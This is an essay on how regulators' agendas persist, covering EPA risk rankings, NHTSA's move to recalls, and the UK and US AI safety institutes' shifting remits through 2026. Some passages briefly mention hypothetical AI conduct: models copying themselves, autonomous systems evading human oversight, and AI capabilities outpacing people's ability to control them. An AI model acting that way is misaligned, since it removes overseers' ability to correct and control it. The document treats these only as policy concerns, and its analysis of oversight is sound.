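One objection to any such ranking is that it hides value judgements. Morgenstern himself asks whether people care more about a low risk of birth defects in future generations or about more cases of gastroenteritis today, which toxicologists can't answer. Because the rankings were separate, the experts didn't have to weigh cancers against harm to fish, but each group still had to decide such things as whether a harm in the distant future should count for less. A later reader who sees a problem rated "medium" can't tell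 how much of the rating comes from measurement and how much from these choices.

Another objection is that a ranking by total harm ignores who suffers it, and the 1987 study left out whether a risk was equitable or voluntary. Suppose two pollutants each cause 100 cancers a year. One spreads across a country of 250 million people and gives each of them a yearly risk of 1 in 2.5 million. The other affects only 10,000 people who live near smelters, and their yearly risk is 1 in 100. Most people would probably say the smelters should come first, even though the totals are equal. Some of the public concern about waste sites may have been about this kind of unequal exposure, and not just a mistake about the size of the risk.

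The list of problems can also distort the result. The EPA's experts took their 31 problems largely from existing programmes, so the list left out the loss of biological diversity. The board's ecologists, who were free to add problems, put it in their highest group.

People can also use a ranking for purposes its authors did not intend. Supporters of requiring cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protections used *Unfinished Business* to argue their case, although the experts had not compared the costs of controlling the 31 problems.

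### Whether budgets followed the rankings

The EPA changed its procedures after 1987, but there is little sign that it moved much money as a result. In *EPA Management Review* (1988), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the EPA link its planning more directly to its budget decisions. GAO also attributed the mismatch between risk and spending partly to the dozen or so environmental statutes, which left the agency little freedom to set priorities across its programmes. Six years after the original study, in *Management Issues Facing the Environmental Protection Agency* (1993), GAO was still urging it to set those priorities according to risk.

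In about 2000, EPA officials told a Senate committee that staff who proposed new spending had to describe how much risk it would reduce, and that the research office used relative risk when it ranked its projects each year. During the 1990s the agency also spent about $1 million a year helping states, localities and tribes make their own comparisons. But the officials said that comparative risk would most likely never determine budgets mechanically, because legal deadlines, community concerns, costs and environmental justice also mattered. They gave no figures for money moved from low-ranked problems to high-ranked ones. The rankings clearly gave officials a new way to argue for money, but this testimony isn't enough to show that the rankings redirected the budget.

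### The auto safety agency's move from standards to recalls

Congress passed the law behind the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 1966. The agency's main job was to write standards that would force carmakers to introduce safety technology. Congress added the power to oversee recalls of defective vehicles almost as an afterthought. By the mid-1980s, according to Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), NHTSA had largely stopped writing significant standards and was concentrating on recalls.

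Mashaw and Harfst, both lawyers, attribute much of the change to the courts. Courts decided ten cases over NHTSA's rules between 1968 and 1978, and the agency lost six. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable, which was hard to supply when a rule was meant to introduce technology that few cars had. In 1972, a court rejected a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency had not specified its crash-test dummies precisely enough. Judges were much more lenient about recalls, where NHTSA had to show only that more than a trivial number of safety-related parts had failed, even if nobody had been hurt.

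Congress also pushed NHTSA away from setting safety standards and toward recalls. The 1972 ruling left carmakers free to use a device that kept a car from starting until its occupants fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned NHTSA from requiring it, although safety advocates thought it might save 10,000 lives a year. The same law strengthened recalls by making manufacturers pay for repairs and giving the agency power to demand documents and inspect factories. The White House then began to require cost-benefit reviews of safety standards, but not of recalls.

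Recalls also produce large numbers that are easy to report. About 15 million vehicles were subject to recall from 1966 to 1970, and more than 39 million from 1976 to 1980. Lives saved by a standard are harder to count, because someone has to estimate how many people would have died without it. This may have made recalls more attractive to the agency, though Mashaw and Harfst emphasize legal and political pressure. Recall totals are a poor measure of safety. In a national crash survey that NHTSA published in 2008, vehicle failure accounted for only 2.4% of crashes, and some of those failures came from age or bad maintenance. Still, one statistical study that Mashaw and Harfst cite suggests that recalling a model reduces its accidents by about 10%. But the Center for Progressive Reform's *Defective* points out that relying on recalls usually means that people get hurt before anyone fixes the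 defect.

The law professor Cary Coglianese disputes much of this history in *Testimony of Cary Coglianese* (2013), which he gave to a Senate subcommittee. He agrees that NHTSA issued fewer rules in its second decade, about 19 a year compared with 49 in the first, but the timing doesn't fit the theory that the courts caused the decline. After three court defeats in 1972, the agency averaged 56 rules a year for the next four years. Its proposals for new rules fell sharply only after Congress intervened in October 1974. Coglianese also objects to the recall totals because they include recalls that manufacturers began themselves. The number of defect recalls that NHTSA initiated fell just after the 1972 defeats.

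He offers three other explanations for the decline: a shrinking budget, weaker public support and the normal life cycle of a regulator. A new agency has to write rules for every part of the car, and then it has fewer parts left to cover. NHTSA had 46 standards by 1974 and added only 19 more by 2003. Clarence Ditlow, a safety campaigner, was more critical in his own testimony. He said that NHTSA had issued more standards in its first five years than in the next forty, and that Congress had ordered most of the major ones that came later.

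Mashaw and Harfst reply that the number of rules is a poor guide to their importance. They calculate from NHTSA's estimates that seven standards, all originating in the early 1970s or earlier, account for 97.5% of the lives that the agency's standards saved in 2002. Coglianese points out that the required safety equipment cost an average of $760 per car in 1991–2001, up from $268 in 1968–78. These findings are compatible because most of the added cost came from upgrades to two of the old standards. NHTSA kept writing rules, but its most important later rules concerned subjects it had taken up at the start.

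Coglianese's dates suggest that the 1972 rulings were not the only cause, and they strengthen the case that Congress mattered. Whatever the mix of causes, NHTSA's first priority, writing standards, did not become permanent. Around the turn of the century, new laws pushed the agency back towards writing standards, but the new ones served little of the original purpose. Mashaw and Harfst find that they mostly required equipment that carmakers were already installing or planning to install.

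### How deadlines and lawsuits set the order of work

Congress also controls an agency's agenda by deciding what it must do first. Wilson Quarterly's *Learning Lessons* (1987) reports that the Clean Air Act of 1970 did not let the EPA prioritize the greatest known threats to health. The act gave smog the same weight as airborne lead and arsenic, which were far more dangerous. Later laws often set the agency's tasks and deadlines. Morgenstern writes that the EPA could not afford to meet all these goals, that no statute specified which ones to drop, and that nobody accepted "we were working on something more important" as an excuse.

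A deadline matters partly because it makes a lawsuit against an agency easier to win. American courts can order an agency to take an action it has unreasonably delayed. But judges usually defer to the agency's priorities unless a statute sets a specific date, according to the online law textbook Open Casebook. Suppose an agency can write one rule a year. Three minor rules have deadlines, and a fourth, on a much graver risk, has none. A manager who wants to stay out of court will write the three minor rules first, which delays the fourth by three years. Europe's data protection authorities face a similar problem when they have to put complaints ahead of their own investigations.

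Lawmakers can choose how tightly to bind an agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* distinguishes nonbinding target dates, hard deadlines, and deadlines with penalties for missing them. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* observes that a deadline can hold an agency to the goals of the lawmakers who passed it even after they lose power. This kind of lock-in is deliberate. Several agencies, including the EPA, have had hundreds of deadlines.

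Even so, agencies often miss statutory deadlines. Sylvester (2024) reports that federal agencies missed more than 1,400 between 1995 and 2014, over half of those Congress set in that period. In one extreme case, agencies were due to start rejecting substandard identity cards in 2025, 17 years after the original deadline.

A high rate of missed deadlines shows that deadlines don't fully control the order of work, but it doesn't measure how much they change it. A rule issued two years late may still have appeared five years sooner than it would have without a deadline, and the figures omit the work staff set aside to write it. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, study which political and administrative conditions affect the timing of these rules, and count a rule that never appears as the extreme form of delay. To find out whether deadlines crowd out other work,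 a researcher would also need to track tasks without deadlines.

### Attention across 20 policy areas

The EPA and NHTSA are only two agencies, and scholars may have chosen to study them because they had unusual problems. *Agenda Influence Under Information Asymmetry* (2026), a preprint, covers 20 policy areas from the 93rd to the 114th Congress (1973 to the start of 2017). It combines data from the Comparative Agendas Project, which sorts government activity by topic, with measures of the capacity of congressional committees and federal agencies. Twenty policy areas over 22 Congresses give up to 440 combinations, so the analysis can follow each area over time and compare it with others.

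The preprint is mainly about when agencies influence Congress's agenda. In stable periods, agencies had a greater presence when Congress had more capacity, such as committee staff. They substituted for congressional capacity only when attention shifted abruptly and one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. At those times, the agencies best equipped to make policy got disproportionate access.

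The result most relevant to lock-in is that the structure of attention in each area followed its own path as the area matured, regardless of how much capacity Congress or the agencies had. If this is right, hiring more experts at an agency will not by itself change how legislators divide their attention.

This is evidence that agendas persist, but it doesn't fully explain why. The preprint attributes the pattern to path dependence, but a policy area could also stay on a steady course because its underlying problems change slowly. The 440 observations of existing areas can't show what would have happened if Congress had started each one differently. The preprint measures attention in Congress, whereas the EPA's critics were concerned with staff and money inside an agency. Its data end in early 2017, so they don't show how attention to AI has developed since the first safety institutes opened.

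### What carries over to AI bodies

AI bodies probably share the EPA's problem with data. Staff measure the risks they already work on, and can then use the measurements to ask for more money. A cyber team can show a minister a graph of what each new model can do, while a team that wants to start on an unmeasured risk may have nothing comparable. Asking experts to rank the risks will help only if the organisers look beyond the existing teams when they draw up the list. Anyone who ranks AI risks, as 272 experts have done, also faces the EPA's difficulty of comparing very different kinds of harm.

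An AI body could, like NHTSA, move towards the work that meets least resistance, though the resistance would often have a different source. Most safety institutes issue no binding orders for companies to challenge in court, but they depend on those companies for access, so they may drift towards the tests that developers welcome. An institute may also come to judge itself by the number of models it has tested. Like the number of cars recalled, that figure is easy to report but a poor measure of harm prevented. The EU's AI Office has binding powers, so it is more likely to face NHTSA's original difficulty of proving that a safeguard is practicable before companies have widely adopted it.

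Most institutes have no statutory duties and deadlines like the EPA's, so an institute can change direction as soon as ministers tell it to, and nobody can sue it for missing a deadline on bias. Its early choices should therefore be easier to reverse than the EPA's were. But no law protects its useful work from a minister who dislikes it. Any lock-in would have to come mainly from its staff, tools and partners.

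AI also changes much faster than the things older regulators oversaw. Mashaw and Harfst note that a new car standard may take six to eight years to show significant benefits, because old cars leave the road slowly. The EPA could spend nine months ranking waste sites and pesticides, knowing both would still be there when it finished. AI developers release new models several times a year, so a ranking can be out of date before it affects a budget. Rapid change may weaken lock-in by making old tests obsolete, but it also leaves less time to correct a bad choice. In 1993, auditors were still giving the EPA much the same advice its own experts had given in 1987. That six-year gap is about twice as long as any AI safety institute has existed.

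## Institutional records from the United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the two oldest AI safety institutes and has worked under three prime ministers from two parties. Ministers have renamed it, changed its remit and broken up its parent department, and have usually explained these decisions in dated documents. The documents are good evidence of ministers' aims and stated reasons, but weaker evidence of how staff spent their time, because the institute doesn't publish staff numbers by team.

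### The taskforce and the Bletchley summit

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. At first it aimed as much to help Britain build and use large AI models as to address their dangers. By September ministers had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, was hiring researchers to test for severe risks. Its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as well as AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, its work on AI in public services and on British AI capacity stayed behind in the science department.

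Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that same week. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction published beforehand, set out the summit's scope. It defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including physical, psychological and economic harms, whether they affect one person or the whole world. This is about as broad as the definition Harding and Kirk-Giannini later recommended.

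The summit itself was much narrower. It had about 100 participants and lasted two days, so officials could not cover every risk. They chose two categories: misuse, such as AI help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. They left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to forums such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and to each country's own policies. They said they wanted to avoid duplicating work already under way, not to minimise these risks.

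The agenda was narrower than the broad definition of safety, and the officials relied on other forums to cover the rest. The OECD and the Council of Europe could agree principles and treaties, but neither had a laboratory for testing new models like the one Britain was building.

The Bletchley summit's programme was slightly broader than its scope note. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered misuse, unpredictable advances in capability, and loss of control. The fourth covered the integration of frontier AI into society, including election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality. However, the organisers had already said that the solutions to these societal risks lay elsewhere.

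### The founding paper and the first tests

The institute's founding paper covered societal harms more fully than the summit did. Effects on society were one of the paper's four areas for early testing. Under this heading, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination. Researchers would study some of these after a model's release, using incident reports and data on how people used it. The department also suggested projects on detecting bias in training data and on personalised assistants that show people only what they already agree with. It expected the four areas to expand as the institute grew.

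In the same paper, the department argued for a narrower agenda. It wrote that only governments could run national security tests, because these need very sensitive knowledge, and that the institute should do research that others could not or did not do. A university can test a model for biased answers, but it can't check the model's advice against secret information about weapons. Managers who apply the department's rule strictly will therefore put weapons ahead of bias, even if they think the two risks are equally harmful.

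The first evaluation plan, in February 2024, kept societal impacts as one of four areas and included an early test for bias in the career advice that language models gave. The institute also recruited Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its societal research. But its first results on leading models, published in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, cyberattack, autonomous agents and the strength of safeguards, and included nothing on societal impacts.

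One possible reason is that ministers and managers cared less about societal harms. Another is that these harms take longer to study. A tester can put several hundred chemistry questions to a model in a day, but researchers who want to find out whether a chatbot changes people's beliefs have to recruit volunteers and follow what happens to them. The published results are consistent with both explanations.

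### The renaming of February 2025

Labour won the election of July 2024, and Keir Starmer's government kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later Kyle explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name that June.

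Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. In the letter, he also kept risks from the models themselves on the agenda, citing the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that countries commissioned at Bletchley.

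Kyle gave two main reasons for the new focus: it matched what the public expected of such a body, and AI capabilities relevant to national security had risen clearly over the previous 18 months. The second is a reason to do more security work, but it justifies stopping work on bias only if the two compete for the same people, which Kyle didn't claim. In the announcement, reproduced in the trade body ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, he also presented the change as a way to help the country unleash AI and grow the economy.

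The subjects favoured in the renaming are all ones that the police or the security services deal with. They include fraud and child sexual abuse material, which gained a team just as bias lost its place. Both are present harms, so the renaming was not a case of frontier risks displacing present harms. Discrimination is also unlawful in Britain, but it is mostly a civil matter that the victim has to take to a court or tribunal.

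| Subject | Bletchley scope, 2023 | Founding paper's test areas, 2023 | Kyle's letter, 2025 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattack | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Cybercrime only | Included | Included, as criminal misuse |
| Bias and discrimination | Left to other forums | Included | Excluded | Not among the six subjects |
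| Persuasion and influence | Misinformation left to other forums | Included | Not mentioned | Included |

Hogarth said at the time that the institute had focused on security from the start. Given the advisory board and the first published results, that fairly describes its emphasis, but its remit was broader. The founding paper put both safety and security in scope and included biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to test.

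Two research organisations objected, for different reasons. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the narrower scope of the government's institute could leave unaddressed a range of harms that the previous government had promised to tackle through it. He added that it was unclear whether ministers had another plan.

In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute was more concerned about what the safety institute might take on. It read the partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security, and warned that such systems have security weaknesses. Kyle described the partnership as assessing whether AI could help with dangerous science, which is testing rather than deployment, so the letter alone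 doesn't support AI Now's reading. Later events support it a little, because by October 2026 the government had run two pilots that used frontier models to defend its own computer systems, though that is very different from using them in war.

### Where the excluded work went

Kyle told Onwurah that the department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, meaning independent checks that an AI system does what its supplier claims. But the government had launched the challenge in October 2023, before the institute existed, so the challenge was not set up to take over work that the institute was giving up.

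The challenge was also small, offering up to £400,000 in total to companies and researchers with ways of reducing bias. That is about 0.6% of what the institute now gets in a year. Assurance has had more money. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) mentions an £11 million innovation fund in the government's 2025 plan for the industry. However, that fund supports many kinds of checks, so a company that sells tests of reliability or security could presumably apply as easily as one that looks for discrimination.

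Neither programme replaces the original plan for government scientists to test the most advanced models for bias before and after release. A grant to a firm with a fairer hiring tool doesn't show ministers whether the latest chatbot gives worse advice to women. Existing regulators might fill the gap. Lloyd (2025) pointed out in *AI Security Institute*, a minister's written answer, that data protection, competition and equality laws already apply to AI. But a law against discrimination doesn't provide a team to look for it in new models. These programmes suggest that Birtwistle was right to doubt that there was a plan.

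Other societal research survived under new names. The research agenda of May 2025 had sections on societal resilience and AI's influence over people, which together cover much of what the founding paper called societal impacts. Later that year, institute researchers and university colleagues published a study in *Science* of how conversations with chatbots changed the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The institute's trends report in December 2025 discussed the use of AI for emotional support, which few people would consider a security problem.

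Ministers were slower than the institute to mention its societal research. In October 2025 Lloyd listed the risks under study as cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. The list omitted two of the six subjects on the institute's own agenda, both of them societal. The renaming mainly cut research on bias and free speech, but someone who read only ministers' statements would conclude that it had ended societal research altogether.

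It is harder to say whether security crowded out bias. A single letter excluded bias and added a team for security, which suggests that both changes came from Kyle wanting a body that dealt with crime and national security. No public record shows managers moving a post or a grant from bias to security. Whatever the cause, the institute stopped looking for bias, and the effect on people harmed by biased models is the same.

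### Seventeen days without early access

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and immediately reorganised the government. He merged the science department with the business and trade department and returned responsibility for digital policy to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). Ball wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) that Burnham had scattered technology policy across government. Four months later, the institute's website still listed it under the old science department.

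This upheaval had little visible effect on what the institute studied, but a decision in Washington had a much bigger effect. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1.

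On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) presented the news as a sign that the administration was softening towards international work on AI safety. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is also the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was probably longer for Anthropic's models. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* on 25 September that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

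While the request stood, British officials could not restore early access by reordering the institute's priorities, because every test that needs an unreleased model was affected. The institute could have continued work that doesn't need one, such as surveys, studies of how people use older chatbots, and tests of models that anyone can download. If companies withheld models for a year, the institute might shift towards this work without anyone deciding that it mattered more. Seventeen days is too short to show whether that would happen.

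### Security measures and new money in October

On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report, the government published measures on AI and security. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the two pilots with frontier models had helped find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government computer systems, and ministers planned to extend the pilots. Ministers would also consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including for cases where an autonomous system evades human oversight. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Officials would look at how to collect reports of near misses, which would give an oversight body evidence of a danger before it had done much damage.

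In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech on the same day, Narayan (2026) addressed present harms, speaking of a ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent and a social media ban for under-16s. But Narayan named Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, as the partner working on new social harms, and described the institute as the body that tests advanced systems and helps to shape technical standards. Officials drew the same division of labour for Bletchley, and it is now part of the structure of government.

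The Budget later that month gave the institute an extra £120 million and set aside £100 million for a national laboratory for AI and biosecurity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The £120 million would nearly triple the institute's £66 million budget if it covered one year, or add £40 million a year, about 60%, if it were spread over three.

Ministers justified the package by the need to withstand cyber, biological and other threats from AI. A proposal to test models for bias would therefore have had little chance of getting the money, and the growth in funding can't have taken much away from bias testing inside the institute. The Budget documents of a single year can't show whether the Treasury would have spent any of the money on work against discrimination if nobody had been worried about security.

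### The letter of 29 November

The institute also influences what ministers worry about. On 29 November its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The next day Burnham read out two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Committee member Byrne published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

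In the first passage, the directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They considered it highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement. In the second, they said they believed, but were highly uncertain, that "on the current course" AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

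Burnham told the committee that humans must remain in control of AI and proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI as a force for good. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and plans for an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The institute was to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. In 2023 a minister had called the existence of some AI risks contentious, but by 2026 the prime minister's policy centred on loss of control.

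The two passages give the directors' judgement and refer to evidence without presenting any. Burnham's own statistic was that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. There had also been a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and early signs suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. Criminals using AI to break into a ministry is a different risk from AI escaping human control. Politically, though, the attacks seem to have made people more willing to listen to a warning about loss of control. If so, attention to one risk increased attention to another instead of crowding it out.

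The letter also shows how an early choice can reinforce itself. The government hired people in 2023 to study loss of control, and in 2026 it asked them what to worry about. They may well be right, but the prime minister is less likely to get a similar letter about discrimination because nobody at the institute has the job of writing one.

### The debate over legal powers

The institute still has no legal powers, although its remit has changed several times. In March 2025 Feryal Clark, then the minister responsible for AI, told Parliament that the government still intended to legislate on the most powerful systems. By July the emphasis had shifted. When asked about statutory powers for the institute, Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI where people use it. Lloyd gave much the same answer in October, and so did Narayan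 in the Commons in May 2026, according to Westminster Brief.

That answer doesn't cover unreleased models, which nobody is using yet. Access to these models is the institute's main advantage over outside researchers, and no existing regulator can demand that access for it.

The events of September made this weakness harder to ignore, but they didn't immediately lead to new powers. Narayan said in October that the government would legislate wherever necessary. The cyber bill that Burnham promised to pass sets tougher rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties don't give the institute a right to test AI models. At the end of November, Burnham was still asking AI companies to be open and offering them the institute's help with evaluations.

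A legal right of access would help if a company refused to cooperate for its own reasons, but in September the obstacle was a foreign government. If the White House again asked an American company to withhold a model, and British law required the company to hand it over, the company could not comply with both. Britain's strongest threat would be to keep the model off its market, which would also hurt British users.

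A statute could also make the agenda harder to change. If Parliament let the institute demand access to models only to test for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, bias would be harder to bring back onto the agenda than it is today, because the testers would have no right to use the models for that purpose. A broadly worded power would avoid this, though companies would probably resist it more.

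Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They suggest that it help build a British industry of independent AI testers and study how one country could verify another's claims about its AI. They write that supporting an industry would take the institute beyond its remit as a security research body and so would need a deliberate political decision. They also warn against stretching its technical staff, and so acknowledge that new subjects would compete with old ones for the same people.

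### The summits after Bletchley

The summits that Britain had started were becoming broader while the institute's remit was becoming narrower. The Seoul summit in May 2024 covered innovation and inclusion as well as safety. Safety was still prominent, and sixteen AI companies promised to say what levels of risk they would consider intolerable and what they would do to stay below them.

The French hosts changed the agenda more thoroughly. Their AI Action Summit, in February 2025, had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety fell mostly under trust. Britain and the United States declined to sign the final declaration. The British government complained that the declaration was not clear enough about practical governance and did not adequately address national security. Three days later Kyle announced the institute's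 new name. The institute was therefore moving closer to security in the same week that the summit series moved further from it.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Its organisers grouped the programme under people, planet and progress. "Safe and trusted AI" was one of seven working themes, alongside others such as skills, science, social inclusion and access to computing power. Many of the participating countries use AI models but build none at the frontier, so it is understandable that they were interested in more than how those models might be misused.

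By a simple count, safety fell from the whole purpose of the meeting to a seventh of it. Its share shrank, as in the example of the growing bias team, but this doesn't show that leaders would otherwise have spent the extra time on safety. Some might not have come to a meeting only about safety. The smaller share was a real loss, however, if the summits were the only occasion on which heads of government discussed frontier risks together.

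The summits had no permanent staff, laboratory or statute to lock in an agenda, and each host could write a new programme, so Britain's choice of subjects at Bletchley lasted about as long as Britain was in charge. The parts that lasted had staff, such as the International AI Safety Report, whose chair had a secretariat housed at the institute. Kyle then cited that report as a reason to keep studying loss of control. In 2023 officials had sent bias to other forums because the summit was for frontier risks. By 2026 frontier risks needed another forum too, and Burnham took loss of control to the G20.

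### What persisted and what ministers changed

Weapons, cyberattack and loss of control have been on the British agenda since the autumn of 2023, through a change of party and two changes of prime minister. Burnham even credited Sunak with founding the institute. This persistence isn't yet good evidence of lock-in, because the reasons for choosing these three risks have, if anything, become stronger. A government starting from nothing in December 2026 would very likely choose them again.

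The institute's methods show better signs of lock-in. Its testing software, Inspect, is free, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators have adopted it. These are increasing returns of the kind Arthur described. Inspect can test for bias as easily as for hacking, so it doesn't tie the institute to a particular risk, but it does favour risks that testers can measure by questioning a model. Concentration of power, which they can't measure that way, has stayed off the institute's list of subjects under all three prime ministers.

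Ministers could change a lot quickly. Kyle renamed the institute, removed two subjects and set up a team, all without a vote in Parliament. Burnham dismantled its parent department within days of taking office. But ministers could not quickly create a legal right of access or assemble a team of specialists, and they could not make the White House release a model.

The exclusion of bias has lasted nearly two years, although a minister could end it with another letter, probably because no minister since Kyle has wanted to. If it continues, it will become harder to reverse. Specialists in bias will have built their careers elsewhere, the early tests will be several generations of models out of date, and a minister who changes the remit will find nobody at the institute to do the work.

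## Institutional records from the United States

Britain's Labour government kept the institute it inherited in 2024 and waited seven months before narrowing its remit. The American change of government in January 2025 was more abrupt. Donald Trump had run on a Republican platform that promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and he revoked it on his first day in office. Some of the Biden-era work should have continued despite Trump's opposition to the policy behind it if early choices lock in an agenda, whereas most of it should have stopped if whoever holds office sets the agenda.

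### How the 2023 order divided the work

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), printed in the Federal Register, set out eight principles on safety and security, competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership. Its opening paragraph listed fraud, discrimination, disinformation, job losses and threats to national security together. The order assigned these problems to different agencies.

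The Commerce Department got most of the work on frontier models. Its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had 270 days to write guidelines for testing AI, with a focus on capabilities that could cause harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Energy Department was to build tools to detect whether a model's answers could help create nuclear, chemical or biological threats, and Homeland Security was to deal with risks to critical infrastructure.

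Other agencies were assigned the social risks. The Justice Department was to coordinate the government's civil rights offices, and the Labor Department was to study AI's effect on jobs and write principles for employers. On privacy, the White House budget office was to review the personal data that agencies buy, and NIST was to write guidance on differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what published statistics reveal about any one person.

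The agencies also had different tools. Developers of the most powerful models had to report their training plans and safety test results to the Commerce Department. Until the department set its own threshold, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The results had to cover whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, attempt to influence events, or copy itself. The order did not similarly require developers to report tests for bias. On discrimination, agencies mostly wrote guidance about existing laws.

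Dividing the work among agencies made it less likely that one risk would directly crowd out another, since a civil rights lawyer at the Justice Department would not have tested models for weapons knowledge anyway. But it left each risk dependent on its own agency, and a new president could treat those agencies very differently.

### The AI Safety Institute's first priorities

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same week as the order and placed it inside NIST. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter from that month, lists the institute's stated aims as helping to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing places to test for emerging risks and known impacts. Congress had provided no money for the institute, and NIST had only about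 20 employees working on emerging technologies and responsible AI.

The institute's strategic vision of May 2024 covered methods more than which risks came first. In July it published more specific draft guidelines on misuse of the most capable models, with examples including biological weapons, cyberattacks and sexual images of children. NIST, its parent agency, published a much broader profile of generative AI the same day, listing 12 risks that included harmful bias, privacy, false information and damage to the environment. The new institute was therefore already concentrating on part of NIST's list.

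On 13 September 2024, leaders and staff of the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) heard from 15 organisations, including RAND, the Mozilla Foundation and the National Fair Housing Alliance. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024), participants agreed that risks to national security and cybersecurity could have far-reaching effects in the future, but wanted AISI to cover harms from current uses of AI as well. Some named bias in language models and failures of AI in critical infrastructure such as the water supply, and argued that these could become greater risks if AISI did not address them.

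Participants also disputed the institute's method, saying that testing a model on its own can't reveal its effect on people, because safety depends on where and how people use it. They wanted social scientists among the evaluators and a shared system for reporting harms. If the institute had followed this advice, it would have studied hospitals and employers as well as models, which takes longer and needs different staff. The published summary doesn't report how many participants backed each point, and the hosts had invited people likely to care about social effects. The summary is still good evidence that the institute heard the case for a broader agenda before its first test results came out.

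Those results were still narrow. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyberattack, software development and the strength of safeguards. The same month, the American institute set up a taskforce with defence, energy and intelligence officials to test AI for national security risks. At about this time, Araujo and colleagues reported that some analysts thought the first institutes might neglect fairness and bias.

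The institute did take up another of the participants' requests by working on ways to trace and label synthetic content. They had called such content a worrying risk because of its use in sexual abuse and political deception. The institute's agreements with outside partners covered bias, but its published tests of leading models did not. By the time Trump took office, the institute was already clearly prioritizing frontier risks.

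### What changed in 2025

Repealing the order didn't close the institute, because the order hadn't created it, but no statute protected it. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and the institute's future was uncertain for several months.

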